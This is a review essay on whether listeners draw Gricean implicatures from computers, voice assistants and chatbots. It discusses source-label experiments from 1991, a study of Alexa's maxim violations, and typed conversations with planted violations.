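# Do people apply the cooperative principle to machines? Experiments on implicature from computers, robots and chatbots

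## The cooperative principle and why a machine speaker puts it in question

People routinely understand more than a speaker has said. If Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers that she has to work, he takes her to mean no, although she has said nothing about the party. Linguists call this implied meaning an *implicature*, and pragmatics is the study of how listeners infer such meanings from sentences. The most influential explanation is that listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, which means trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Barb's answer is relevant only if it bears on whether she is going, so Alan takes it as a reason she isn't.

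That explanation was developed for conversation between people. Many of the sentences people now read and hear come from software, including status messages, voice assistants, robots, and chatbots built on large language models. Since 1991, researchers have tested experimentally whether people presume that such sources are cooperative and draw the same inferences from them. The answer matters for the theory because it helps to show what the presumption of cooperation rests on. It also matters in practice because a listener who wrongly presumes cooperation can form a false belief from a true sentence.

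### The principle and its maxims

The British philosopher H. P. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is normally a joint undertaking. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least an accepted direction, and at any given point some remarks would be out of place. The *cooperative principle* is his rough statement of what they expect of each other: each should make the contribution that the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under it he groups more specific rules, the *maxims*, with headings borrowed from Kant:

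- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

Grice thought some maxims matter more than others, since a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than a liar. He doubted whether the ban on saying too much belongs on the list. He also thought the maxims apply beyond language. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

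Grice gives an explanation he calls dull but adequate for why listeners presume that speakers follow the cooperative principle: people do behave this way, they learned to in childhood, and breaking the habit would take effort. He wanted to show the stronger claim that the presumption is reasonable, because anyone who cares about giving and getting information has an interest in cooperative exchanges, but he was not sure he could. The choice between these explanations rarely matters between people, since both lead listeners to presume cooperation. It can matter when the speaker is a machine. Listeners acting from habit would presume cooperation whatever the source, while a reasoned presumption needs some ground for thinking that the source shares the purpose of the exchange.

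Speakers often break the maxims, and the effect depends on whether they do so openly. A speaker who breaks one quietly *violates* it and is, in Grice's phrase, "liable to mislead", because the listener still assumes the speaker is cooperating. A speaker who *flouts* a maxim breaks it so openly that the listener is bound to notice. Grice's example is a teacher's letter for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, which praises only the pupil's English and attendance. To understand the letter, the reader must first rule out unwillingness and ignorance. The teacher would not have written if he were unwilling to help, and he knows enough to say more because the man is his pupil. The reader can then conclude that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not say so in writing.

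When the speaker might not have the information, the listener draws a different conclusion. In another of Grice's examples, one person asks where a friend lives, and the other answers "Somewhere in the South of France", though both know that naming the town would be more useful. The listener infers that the speaker does not know which town it is.

### From "some" to "not all"

Suppose a server fails and the owner of the files on it asks a technician what survived. The technician answers, "Some of the files were backed up." The owner will probably conclude that not all of them were, although the technician could add "in fact, all of them were" without self-contradiction. An inference of this kind, from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, is called a *scalar implicature*. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (Jasbi, Waldon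 and Degen, 2019) sets out the usual derivation, which, applied to the files, runs as follows.

1. The technician said "some". "All" was just as easy to say and would have told the owner more, on a matter the owner plainly cares about.
2. A cooperative speaker who believed that all the files had copies would have said so. The technician did not, and so does not believe it. Here the owner relies on the technician being cooperative.
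3. The technician has checked, and therefore has a settled view on whether all the files have copies. Here the owner relies on the technician being informed.
4. A settled view that is not "all" must be "not all". If the check was sound, the owner can believe it too.

B means "the speaker believes that". Assuming the speaker is cooperative gives ¬B(all), and assuming the speaker is informed gives B(all) ∨ B(¬all). Together they give B(¬all), the implicature. Without the assumption that the speaker is informed, the derivation stops at ¬B(all), which means only that the speaker cannot vouch for all the files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives the example of answering "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" with "Some athletes smoke", which conveys that the speaker does not know. Without the assumption of cooperation, nothing follows, because the technician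 may know that every file is safe.

Suppose every file has a copy, and the technician knows this but also sells data recovery. "Some of the files were backed up" is still true, because if all the files were backed up, some were. But the owner believes that files are missing and pays to have them recovered. This is a *false implicature*. As Grice notes, what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. The technician has misled the owner without lying. A technician with no ill will, who looked in one folder and stopped, could produce the same false belief with the same true sentence if the owner assumed a full check.

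A backup program that prints the sentence may well have checked every file, more thoroughly than any technician would. But if its programmer wrote a template that prints "some" whenever the number of copies is above zero, an owner who infers "not all" from the message is relying on a choice between "some" and "all" that nobody made.

There is a standing objection to Grice's derivation of "not all" from "some". The same reasoning should lead people to take "some" as denying "several of the files" and "13 per cent of the files", which would also have been more informative, yet hardly anyone does. Critics such as the philosopher Wayne Davis conclude that using "some" to convey "not all" is a custom, which speakers pick up from one another as they pick up idioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that implicatures survive even when the speaker is plainly not cooperating. For example,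 a defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank can answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, and everyone in court will see what he is suggesting. The objection matters for the experiments because, if custom alone explains implicatures, it should make little difference who is speaking.

### Listeners adjust to the person speaking

What listeners believe about a speaker affects the inferences they draw, at least when the speaker is human. Some of the clearest evidence concerns adjectives. A listener who hears "Click on the large cup" while looking at a large cup, a small cup, a large apple and a small scarf tends to look at the large cup before hearing "cup". A speaker who chooses words economically would say "large" only to distinguish two things of the same kind, and the cups are the only such pair. Psychologists call this a contrastive inference. In 2011 Grodner and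 Sedivy reported that it disappeared when listeners learned that the speaker had an impairment causing language and social problems, and also heard the speaker over-describe and mislabel things.

Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, repeated the test with recorded speech and 48 students. One group heard a speaker who used adjectives only where they were needed. The other group was told about the impairment and heard an unreliable speaker. Of the 32 filler instructions in that group, 24 contained a superfluous adjective, four were too vague to pick out one object, and four named the wrong thing. The early looks to the large cup appeared with the reliable speaker but were undetectable with the unreliable one. Another 24 students heard the unreliable recordings without being told about any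 impairment, and they behaved like the students who had been told. An unplanned analysis suggests that nine or ten instructions with superfluous adjectives were enough to change how students responded.

It is less clear how much of this comes from wordiness alone. Wu and Cai (2026, *A model of rational interlocutors*) note that in Grodner and Sedivy's own work the effect disappeared when the speaker merely over-described and nobody mentioned an impairment. The vague and mistaken instructions in the later study may have mattered more than their small number suggests.

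People make a different allowance for non-native speakers. In a 2018 study that Wu and Cai review, Fairchild and Papafragou gave native English speakers a short biography of a speaker and asked them to rate how much sense the speaker's written sentences made. Some sentences were true but oddly weak, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", and readers rated these as more sensible when they came from a non-native speaker. In a further experiment, both speakers had moved from China, and readers were lenient only towards the one whose biography mentioned a strong accent. Readers therefore seem to have responded to the speaker's presumed command of English rather than origin.

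A follow-up in 2020 asked participants to write down why a speaker who had looked in a refrigerator said "there are bananas and apples" and left out the pears. They attributed the omission to inability, as opposed to unwillingness, about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a native one. Unlike the ignorant technician, the non-native speaker has seen the pears, and unlike the dishonest one, has no wish to hide them, but may not know the word. In the derivation for the files, the assumption that "all" was just as easy to say would fail.

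### Three hypotheses about machine speakers

Researchers differ on what happens when the speaker is a machine. Clifford Nass and his colleagues, whose work from the 1990s is known as "computers are social actors", hold that people automatically apply the habits they use with other people. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which individuals "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the findings: users returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it, and favoured a computer that belonged to their own team. Nass and his colleagues considered these responses automatic because users showed them while denying that computers deserve such treatment. In a paper on computers as teammates, Nass et al. explicitly assume that the social rules that guide interaction between people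 also apply to computers.

The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2024) connects this to implicature from chatbots in *The unspoken rule of conversation*, drawing on Grice's remark about habit. She writes that people who meet an irrelevant comment look for relevance "at all costs", and that they do the same with a chatbot because they have done it since childhood. She offers no experiment to support this, but her argument predicts that the owner of the files will infer "not all" from the program as readily as from the technician.

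Later work supports the social findings only in part. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggests that the effect may occur only with new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* draws the opposite conclusion for chatbots, which are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer did. Even with chatbots, people seem to carry over only some of their social behaviour. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a review of recent work, politeness towards AI declines over an interaction, and does so faster than between people. But politeness is a poor guide to whether people draw implicatures, since a user can stop saying "please" and still read "some" as "not all".

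A rival account says that people discount what a machine tells them because they think nobody is there to mean anything by it. Its philosophical basis is Grice's definition of implicature. A speaker implicates something only if the listener presumes that the speaker is cooperating and, to keep presuming this, must suppose that the speaker believes the unstated thing. The speaker must also expect the listener to be able to work this out. Connolly argues in *Conversations with Chatbots* that nothing in how chatbots are built gives good reason to credit them with beliefs or intentions. On a strict reading of Grice's definition, they therefore cannot implicate anything, yet they converse capably. Connolly sees this as a problem for theories of conversation and does not predict what listeners will do.

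This picture of the machine yields a prediction only if ordinary listeners share it and interpret the machine's words accordingly. If they do, they should draw fewer or weaker inferences from a machine's words than from the same words from a person, a difference called here the *machine discount*. But listeners may not interpret machines this way. Connolly himself observes that people converse with chatbots while fully aware of how they work. Grice's definition also requires only that the listener *presume* cooperation, and a person can presume it to get an answer, much as a chess player asks what the computer is "threatening".

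The remaining account treats "machine" as too coarse a category. Listeners, on this view, keep a *partner model*, a set of beliefs about what the other party knows, can do and is trying to do, and they adjust to each belief separately. Wu and Cai have worked out part of it mathematically. A listener who hears an utterance *u* looks for the message *m* that most probably lies behind it:

P(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

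The first factor on the right is how likely this partner is to put that message in those words, which depends on the partner's *fidelity*, or how reliably the partner matches words to meanings. The second factor is how likely this partner is to mean such a thing, which depends on how knowledgeable the listener believes the partner to be. A third belief, about the partner's identity (such as age, dialect or role), sets what is typical for both factors. When fidelity is low, the wording is weak evidence, so the listener relies on expectations about what the partner would mean. Those expectations give little guidance if the partner also seems to know little, because such a partner might mean almost anything.

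Wu and Cai place non-native adults and AI systems at opposite corners of this scheme. Listeners trust the non-native speaker's knowledge but make allowances for the wording, whereas they trust the AI's wording but doubt its facts. The illustrations set fidelity at 0.35 and knowledge at 0.85 for the non-native adult, and fidelity at 0.97 and knowledge at 0.25 for the AI. Wu and Cai assumed these values to show the pattern, and they expect the AI's knowledge value to rise as models improve and people update their beliefs about them.

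Both quantities concern ability, and the model has no separate term for the partner's goals. Implicature depends on goals as much as on ability, as the technician with a sideline in data recovery shows. A shopper might think a store's chatbot perfectly informed about the stock and still suspect that it steers customers towards the expensive items. The full version of this account therefore needs beliefs about both goals and ability. It also allows for a stronger inference from the machine than from a person, which neither rival predicts. An owner who thinks that the backup program counts every file, and that technicians cut corners, has better reason to conclude "not all" from the program's message than from a technician's.

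### The source-label method

Experimenters mostly test these ideas by showing every participant the same words and varying only the *source label*, which is what they tell participants about who or what produced the words. Two experiments in 1991 used this design with sentences said to come from a computer, and a much later one used it with messages attributed to ChatGPT. Schechtman et al. used it to study social behaviour. Their participants typed to a computer that gave scripted replies, and were told either that it was running a program or that a person was typing in the next room. Those who believed they were talking to a person did far more of the things people do to establish a relationship. Since the replies came from the same script, their wording cannot explain the difference. A comparison of real chatbot text with real human text could not rule out wording as the explanation, because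 the two differ in length, tone and accuracy.

A label changes several beliefs at once. If the owner of the files learns that the message came from a program rather than a technician, the owner may become more confident that every file was checked, which strengthens the inference to "not all". The owner may also stop believing that anyone chose "some" over "all", which weakens it. Any suspicion of a sales motive may vanish, which strengthens it again. If these shifts cancel out, the experiment finds no effect of the label, and the result looks like automatic carry-over even though all three beliefs have changed. If the inference does weaken, the drop alone does not show whether the owner saw no intention behind the word or doubted the program's knowledge. Wu and Cai discuss this problem in an experiment on irony, in which readers were less ready to take a remark as ironic when it came from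 an artificial companion. The experimenters thought that readers had partly withheld the assumption of an intention behind the words. Wu and Cai show that a low estimate of the machine's knowledge would produce the same result, since a remark that does not fit the situation may simply be a mistake.

Researchers have not settled whom participants take the speaker to be. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers, to test whether people respond to the machine itself or to an unseen person behind it. People using a commercial chatbot might also take the speaker to be the company that runs it.

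Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by asking participants for their reasons, as in the refrigerator study, or by keeping the speaker a machine and varying only its described ability. In 2006, Pearson and colleagues used a start-up screen to present the same computer partner as either a basic or an advanced system, and people reused its words more often when it was presented as basic.

Percentages from different experiments are hard to compare because the measured rate of implicature depends on the response options. Jasbi and colleagues showed people a card with a cat and a dog on it, together with the guess "There is a cat or a dog on the card". When the only options were "right" and "wrong", 38% of judgements were "wrong", which is usually taken as a sign that someone has read "or" as "not both". When "neither" was added as an option, 23% were "wrong" and 11% "neither", so the rate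 is 23% or 34% depending on whether "neither" counts as an implicature. Measuring the effect of labelling a speaker as a machine therefore requires comparing two groups who answered the same question with the same options.

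## Two 1991 experiments with sentences said to come from a computer

In 1991 two groups of psychologists who were not studying computers told some of their participants that the sentences they were reading came from a computer working at random. In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues asked whether a well-known reasoning error arises because participants presume that experimenters are cooperative, so they needed a source that would weaken this presumption. Gibbs, Kushner and Mills asked whether readers rely on an author's intentions when they interpret a metaphor, so they needed a source without intentions.

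### The engineer-lawyer problem

Kahneman and Tversky reported the error in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972). Some participants read that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. They read a few of these descriptions and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. One description was of a man who took no interest in politics or social issues and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Other participants read the same descriptions but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

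Before anyone reads about the man, the chance that he is an engineer is 30% in the first version and 70% in the second. This starting figure is the *base rate*. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine it with the description:

odds of engineer after reading = odds before reading × P(description | engineer) / P(description | lawyer)

The last fraction measures how strongly the description suggests an engineer. Nobody knows its value, but it is the same in both versions, so the final odds should be about 5.4 times as high with 70 engineers as with 30. Participants instead judged that the man was probably an engineer in both versions. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people predict by *representativeness*, which means they consider how well a description matches their picture of an engineer and pay little attention to how many engineers there are.

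Schwarz and colleagues thought the instructions had encouraged this answer. The instructions said that psychologists, whom most people regard as experts on personality, had compiled the descriptions from interviews and tests, and that a panel of experts had made the same judgements very accurately. They also promised a bonus for coming close to the panel's answers. Each person came with a new description, while the base rate stayed the same. Participants who assumed that the experimenter was following the maxim of Relation would conclude that they were supposed to use the descriptions.

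Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, adds that people rely on this presumption more in a laboratory than in ordinary conversation. A participant who asks what a question means may only hear the instructions repeated, and so has to work out the meaning from what the experimenter chose to provide, which may include deliberately irrelevant material.

The inference here is looser than the step from "some" to "not all". It is roughly "they gave me this description, so it must help with the question". Schwarz and colleagues measured it indirectly, by how far the description moved people's answers away from 30%.

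### A psychologist's description and a computer's random draw

Forty-four students visiting an open house at the University of Heidelberg took part, 11 in each of four groups. All read the same sentences about Hans K., a 45-year-old married father of four. He was conservative, careful and ambitious, had no interest in social or political issues, and liked working on his house, sailing and solving mathematical puzzles. The students estimated the probability that he was one of the 30 engineers in a sample of 100.

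For half of the students, a person had written the description. The other half read that a computer had randomly drawn several pieces of information from the file on Hans K. Schwarz and colleagues also varied the kind of problem the students thought they were solving. In the psychology version, psychologists had gathered the information and psychologists were the experts who could solve the task. In the statistics version, unspecified "researchers" had gathered it and the experts were statisticians. The average estimates were:

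| Task presented as | Description written by a person | Sentences drawn by a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology problem | .76 | .40 |
| Statistics problem | .55 | .74 |

By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 30% and ends at 76% has treated the description as about 7.4 times likelier for an engineer than for a lawyer, while someone who ends at 40% has treated it as about 1.6 times likelier. In the psychology version, then, readers treated the sentences as strong evidence when they came from a psychologist and as weak evidence when a computer had drawn them. This makes sense if readers suppose that a psychologist would include the puzzles because they reveal something about the man, whereas a random draw could turn up anything in the file.

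The pattern reversed in the statistics version, where the average estimate was .74 with the computer's sentences and .55 with the researcher's description. A general distrust of computers would have lowered the estimates in both versions. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about statistics trust a random sample because it should represent what is in the file, but have no similar reason to trust a description by a researcher of unknown expertise. On this reading, the students judged which information was relevant to their task, and the computer's involvement could make the information seem more or less relevant.

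Another experiment in the same article involved no computer but supports the idea that participants look for what the experimenter wants. Forty-eight students at the University of Illinois estimated the probability that a man called Jack was an engineer, again with 30 engineers in a sample of 100. The average estimate was .62 when they read only about Jack, .73 when they read about another man first, and .51 when they had already made an estimate about Jack for a sample with 10 engineers. Participants seem to have assumed that they were meant to use whatever information varied.

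### How much the result can bear

The fall from .76 to .40 is statistically significant (p < .005) despite the small groups, but its size is uncertain. The published tests imply a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 59 percentage points. The rise from .55 to .74 is much less certain (p = .10), with an interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 42. The interaction, which tests whether the computer label had the same effect in both versions, is significant (p < .002). This is enough to reject the idea that people distrusted the computer equally in both versions, but not to establish that the label raised estimates in the statistics version. Schwarz and colleagues had described their predictions for that version as less clear.

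The students' estimates may also not have reflected their own beliefs about Hans K. Because the students were offered a bonus for matching the experts, one might have written 40% simply because he or she expected psychologists to give little weight to a random printout.

Layout is another problem. The person's description was a typed paragraph, while the computer's sentences came on a printout, each on its own numbered line, with arbitrary numbers. A numbered list looks like data, which might have made it seem more useful for a statistics problem and less useful for a psychology problem. Schwarz and colleagues raise this possibility, but their article is inconsistent about who saw the list. It was the students with the computer's sentences according to the method section, but those with the statistics problem according to the discussion. If the method section is right, the layout changed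 whenever the label did, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The most serious problem for drawing conclusions about machines is that the computer picked sentences at random. It also wrote none of them, since they came from a file that psychologists or researchers had compiled. The students may have discounted the sentences because a machine had picked them, or because nobody had picked them with a purpose. A psychologist who picked sentences at random might have produced the same .40, and a program designed to find the most revealing sentences might have produced something close to .76. Schwarz and colleagues tested neither case, so the effect of random selection can't be separated from the effect of using a machine.

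A later experiment removed the randomness but added a different complication. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people online to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive, given a selling price of either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from "a major retailer", people estimated the cost at $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. They apparently assumed the seller had a reason to be exact. Other participants chose three online stores and watched a program calculate the average price. They estimated the cost at $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, which was not a reliable difference.

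The inference disappeared even though the program was not drawing at random. But the program reported an average, whereas the retailer reported its own price. Arithmetic determines an average, so a shop assistant with a calculator would have had no more choice between $30 and $29.75 than the program did. Zhang and Schwarz also treat the retailer as a human communicator, although there was no identifiable person behind its price. The clearest contrast in the experiment is between a chosen number and a calculated one.

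People can disregard an estimate's precision for reasons unrelated to machines. Zhang and Schwarz found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012) that people normally trust an estimate more when it is given in finer units, such as days instead of years, but not when they doubt that the communicator is being cooperative.

The 2013 article goes further than the data when it cites the Heidelberg experiment as having shown that people attribute more communicative intent to a human communicator than to automated messages. Schwarz and colleagues inferred a difference in perceived intention from the students' probability estimates and did not ask them about anyone's intentions. The computer in their experiment was also a random one.

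### Metaphors by poets or by a random program

Gibbs, Kushner and Mills gave people metaphors ("A family album is like a museum"), literal comparisons ("An art gallery is like a museum") and anomalous sentences ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). Some participants believed that famous twentieth-century poets had written the sentences, while others believed that a computer program had generated them at random from a list of words.

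In one experiment, participants rated how meaningful the sentences were. They rated both metaphors and literal comparisons higher when they believed that poets rather than a computer had written them. The result for literal comparisons is surprising, because an art gallery is like a museum no matter who says so. Perhaps readers assumed that a poet meant something more by the comparison. In another experiment, participants wrote out their interpretations, and they gave more of them for comparisons they believed poets had written.

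The remaining experiment measured how quickly people decided whether each sentence was meaningful. When they thought poets had written the sentences, they accepted metaphors faster but rejected anomalous comparisons more slowly. The delay fits Grice's account well. Readers who presume that a poet meant something by comparing a tortoise shell to an art gallery will look for a connection, and they can dismiss the sentence only after failing to find one. They have less reason to search if they think a program put the words together by chance.

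A simpler explanation is that readers who hear that famous poets wrote the sentences may expect most of them to be meaningful and be ready to answer "yes" before reading anything. That bias would also speed up acceptances and slow down rejections, without any difference in how people interpret the sentences.

Lerche, Christmann and Voß (2018), in *Impact of context information on metaphor elaboration*, tested this explanation with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence towards one of two boundaries, here "meaningful" and "not meaningful". In this model, a reader who is biased in advance starts closer to one boundary, while a reader who finds meaning in the sentence more easily starts in the same place but moves faster. These produce different patterns of fast and slow answers, so the model can distinguish them even when average times cannot. In a new experiment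 built on the same idea, they found that information about the source affected the speed of processing but not the starting bias, which supports the original interpretation.

The design still has the same confound as the Heidelberg experiment, and adds another. The poets were human, had intentions and were famous for writing well, while the program was a machine with no intentions and no skill. Two more groups would have helped: one reading sentences that a person had assembled by drawing words from a hat, and one reading sentences from a program built to compose good metaphors.

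### From a random program to a chatbot

The two experiments make it hard to argue that people presume cooperation purely from habit, whatever the source. Participants who learned that the words had been selected at random generally gave them less weight, at least when the task gave them no reason to value a random sample. This does not show that people withhold the presumption from machines simply because they are machines, since random selection makes it unusually clear that nobody chose the words for the reader.

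Recent work on poetry uses a label closer to present-day AI. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 466 people rated poems labeled with either a modern poet's name or "an AI program". The same poems scored 0.81 points higher under the poet's name. People who had no information about the source rated the AI-written poems 1.12 points above the human-written ones. The label therefore affected ratings even though it didn't mention randomness. But the ratings don't measure what readers took the poems to imply, and a poet's name may suggest effort or talent as well as intention.

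In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers guessed whether a person or an AI had written each poem and rated how much sense it made. The average rating was 2.4 for poems they believed to be human and 1.3 for poems they believed to be AI-written. Since readers made their own guesses, they may have found less sense in a poem because they thought it came from an AI, or guessed AI because the poem made little sense to them.

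Unlike the output of the two 1991 programs, a chatbot's reply depends on what the user asked, and this difference matters more than the chatbot's fluency. A user has reason to expect a relevant reply without believing that the chatbot intends to give one, as long as they think that its developers built it to answer questions and that it usually does. The user may still allow for occasional errors, which is different from expecting replies to be selected at random. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), for example, participants more often attributed an ill-fitting comment to a misunderstanding when they believed it came from an AI.

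Suppose a student in Heidelberg had asked a chatbot to search the file on Hans K. for anything that bears on his profession, and it had returned the sentence about mathematical puzzles. Neither a psychologist nor chance would have picked the sentence. It should then regain most of its weight if the low estimate of .40 came from the random draw, but the estimate should stay low if it came from a machine being involved.

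## How users react when a voice assistant or chat partner breaks a maxim

Unlike the random programs of 1991, a voice assistant is supposed to give relevant answers, so a user who asks for the weather in Seattle and hears the weather in Portland knows it has made a mistake. Studies of how people react to such mistakes seem to conflict. In some, users complain when a machine breaks Grice's maxims, which suggests that they hold it to the same rules as a person. In others, people trying to tell a machine from a human often take a broken maxim as evidence that they are talking to a machine, so they may expect machines to break the rules.

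### Complaints about Alexa

In the autumn of 2019, Amazon researchers invited 23 people to a laboratory in Seattle to use Alexa, the company's voice assistant (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021, *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*). All the participants had Alexa at home and used it at least a few times a week. A screen showed prompts for things to try, which the researchers had designed to produce failures as well as successes. Participants rated Alexa's replies from one to five, and a researcher in the room often asked them to explain a rating. The sessions produced 2,279 exchanges, of which 1,913 were rated.

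The researchers then marked every exchange in which Alexa might have broken a maxim. They also searched the participants' comments for remarks that matched one. For example, when a participant gave a three because the reply "isn't really what I asked for", the researchers counted the comment as referring to Relation. The participants did not sort anything, and Panfili and colleagues do not report checking whether different researchers would have sorted the exchanges the same way.

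| Maxim | Possible violations by Alexa | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 471 | 2.86 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

Violations of Relation were the most common and had the lowest ratings, and participants mentioned relevance far more often than anything else when they explained a low score. Sometimes Alexa got the subject of a question wrong, as when a participant asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo and heard about a place in Portugal. It also gave the wrong information about the right subject, such as the temperature when someone asked what they had named their thermostat. The low ratings are better evidence about users than the number of violations, which mostly reflects Alexa's engineering, since a speech recognition error or a fault at almost any later step can produce an irrelevant reply.

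Participants objected to too little information but rarely to too much. One who asked Alexa about different kinds of bananas and heard only about red ones rated the answer a two. Another gave a five to a reply that began with a full paragraph from Wikipedia on astronomy. A list of restaurants in Paris that gave their distance from Seattle to a tenth of a mile got a four and no comment. Panfili and colleagues suggest that users see Alexa as a way to access the internet, where plenty of detail is normal. Complaints about Manner were mainly that Alexa spoke too fast. Participants almost never questioned whether an answer was true.

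A low rating for an irrelevant answer doesn't necessarily show that users apply Grice's maxims. People would also give a low rating to a search engine that returned the wrong page, without thinking of it as a partner in conversation. Panfili and colleagues reply that their participants did treat the exchange as cooperative. One said of Alexa, "She did the very best that she could", and another took the blame for a bad answer for having asked too vague a question. These remarks are suggestive, but nobody in the study put the same questions to a human assistant, so the claim that users treat Alexa differently from a person relies on the researchers' own sense of how people would react to one.

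### A maxim of priority

Some complaints did not fit any of the four maxims. One participant was annoyed when Alexa interrupted a request for a timer with "Timer for how long?", although participants did not mind talking over Alexa. Another disliked the tips that Alexa added after giving the weather. Panfili and colleagues therefore propose a further maxim, Priority, under which humans take conversational precedence over AI. They argue that this inequality exists because one speaker is a machine, whereas the inequality between a lawyer and a witness depends on the setting.

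There is little evidence for this. The participant who complained about the interruption still gave the reply a four, and the one who complained about the tips gave a five. The rule may also apply to anyone in a serving role, since a customer might resent a waiter who interrupts an order or recommends a dish nobody asked about. Unlike Grice's maxims, Priority governs who may speak and when, and does not help a listener work out what a speaker means. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) instead adds benevolence and transparency to Grice's list.

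### Planted violations in typed conversations

Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet (2019), in *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, deliberately included maxim violations in online conversations. They recruited 86 native English speakers to have two typed conversations of up to 15 minutes each, one with a person and one supposedly with an AI, and then say which was which. The same psychology student played both partners, using the name Andrew each time.

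The student wrote normally when playing the human Andrew, but when playing the AI he followed one of three rules, depending on the participant's group. To break Quantity, he gave too little information, such as answering "Maybe" when asked whether he had pets. To break Relation, he ignored everything that had come before. When one participant said he had three children, the student replied "Cool" and asked what he liked to do in general. To break Manner, he put his clauses in random order, as in "What made you quit? Alright." Using a person instead of a real chatbot kept differences in vocabulary and grammar from adding other violations.

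Jacquet and colleagues measured how long participants took to reply. Long messages take longer to read and to write, so they used the conversations with the human Andrew to estimate a normal time in seconds:

normal time = 9.2 + 0.15*a* + 0.36*b* − 0.0004*ab*

*a* is the number of characters in Andrew's message and *b* the number in the reply. A 40-character message and a 30-character reply give about 25.5 seconds. The table shows how much the actual times in conversations with the AI Andrew differed from the estimates, and how many participants correctly picked him as the AI.

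| Andrew's message | All | Men | Women | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | −1.2 s | −1.4 s | −1.0 s | |
| Too little information (Quantity) | +0.9 s | +3.1 s | −1.4 s | 17 of 30 |
| Earlier messages ignored (Relation) | +7.6 s | +3.9 s | +12.0 s | 20 of 27 |
| Clauses in random order (Manner) | +2.7 s | +5.5 s | +0.2 s | 18 of 29 |

Irrelevance had the clearest effect. Participants took almost nine seconds longer to reply to an irrelevant message than to an ordinary one from the same partner (p < .001), and only the Relation group identified the AI at a rate above chance. The effects of Quantity and Manner on reply times were weaker and were significant only among men.

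The evidence for these gender differences is weak. When Jacquet and colleagues compared men and women directly, they found no reliable difference for any of the three maxims, and they ask readers to treat the gender differences only as hypotheses. Their analysis also treats more than a thousand replies as independent, although each participant wrote many of them, which can make weak effects look stronger than they are. The guesses are also less clear-cut than they seem, because the Relation group did better than chance, but its 20 out of 27 is not reliably different from 17 out of 30.

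It is also unclear what the delay measures. Jacquet and colleagues treat it as a measure of the effort needed to work out what Andrew meant. But an irrelevant message often changes the subject, so the participant has to think of something new to say. In a test of this kind, the participant may also pause to consider whether only a machine would have written the message.

### Rude programs can seem human

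A speaker can break some maxims without seeming like a machine. In *Turing Test and Conversation*, Saygın (1999) gave 87 readers 14 excerpts from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges chat by text and try to tell computer programs from people. One questionnaire asked which maxims each speaker had broken, and another asked whether the computer seemed human-like. About half the readers filled in the questionnaire on maxims first, before learning that any speaker was a computer. The rest filled in the two questionnaires in the opposite order.

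In one excerpt, a program answered a question about typing speed by saying that men on average run faster than women. Only 5% of one group of readers and 12% of the other found it human-like. A program that recited the geography of Western Australia to someone from Perth seemed human-like to 10% and 15%. But a program that played a touchy cleaner and swore at the judge seemed human-like to 98% and 78%, although most readers agreed that it had behaved inappropriately. Readers presumably thought that a person was more likely than a program to lose their temper.

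Readers who had not yet heard about the computers noticed that something was wrong, but some explained it in human terms, writing that a speaker must be on drugs, mentally ill or in kindergarten. Saygın argues that judges who know a machine may be present have an easier explanation, that the speaker is a computer, so they don't bother to work out an implicature. Her questionnaires did not test this, because they did not ask what the messages implied, but it is a plausible account of how a listener can notice a violation and draw no further meaning from it. Saygin and Cicekli (2002), in *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, therefore named cooperation as the greatest challenge in building programs that converse well.

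### Why a complaint is not an inference

The complaints and the guesses conflict only if "expect" means the same thing in both cases. A user can think a machine ought to follow a maxim, which is a norm, without predicting that it will. Similarly, a commuter who thinks trains ought to run on time may predict that tonight's train will be late, and complain without being surprised when it is.

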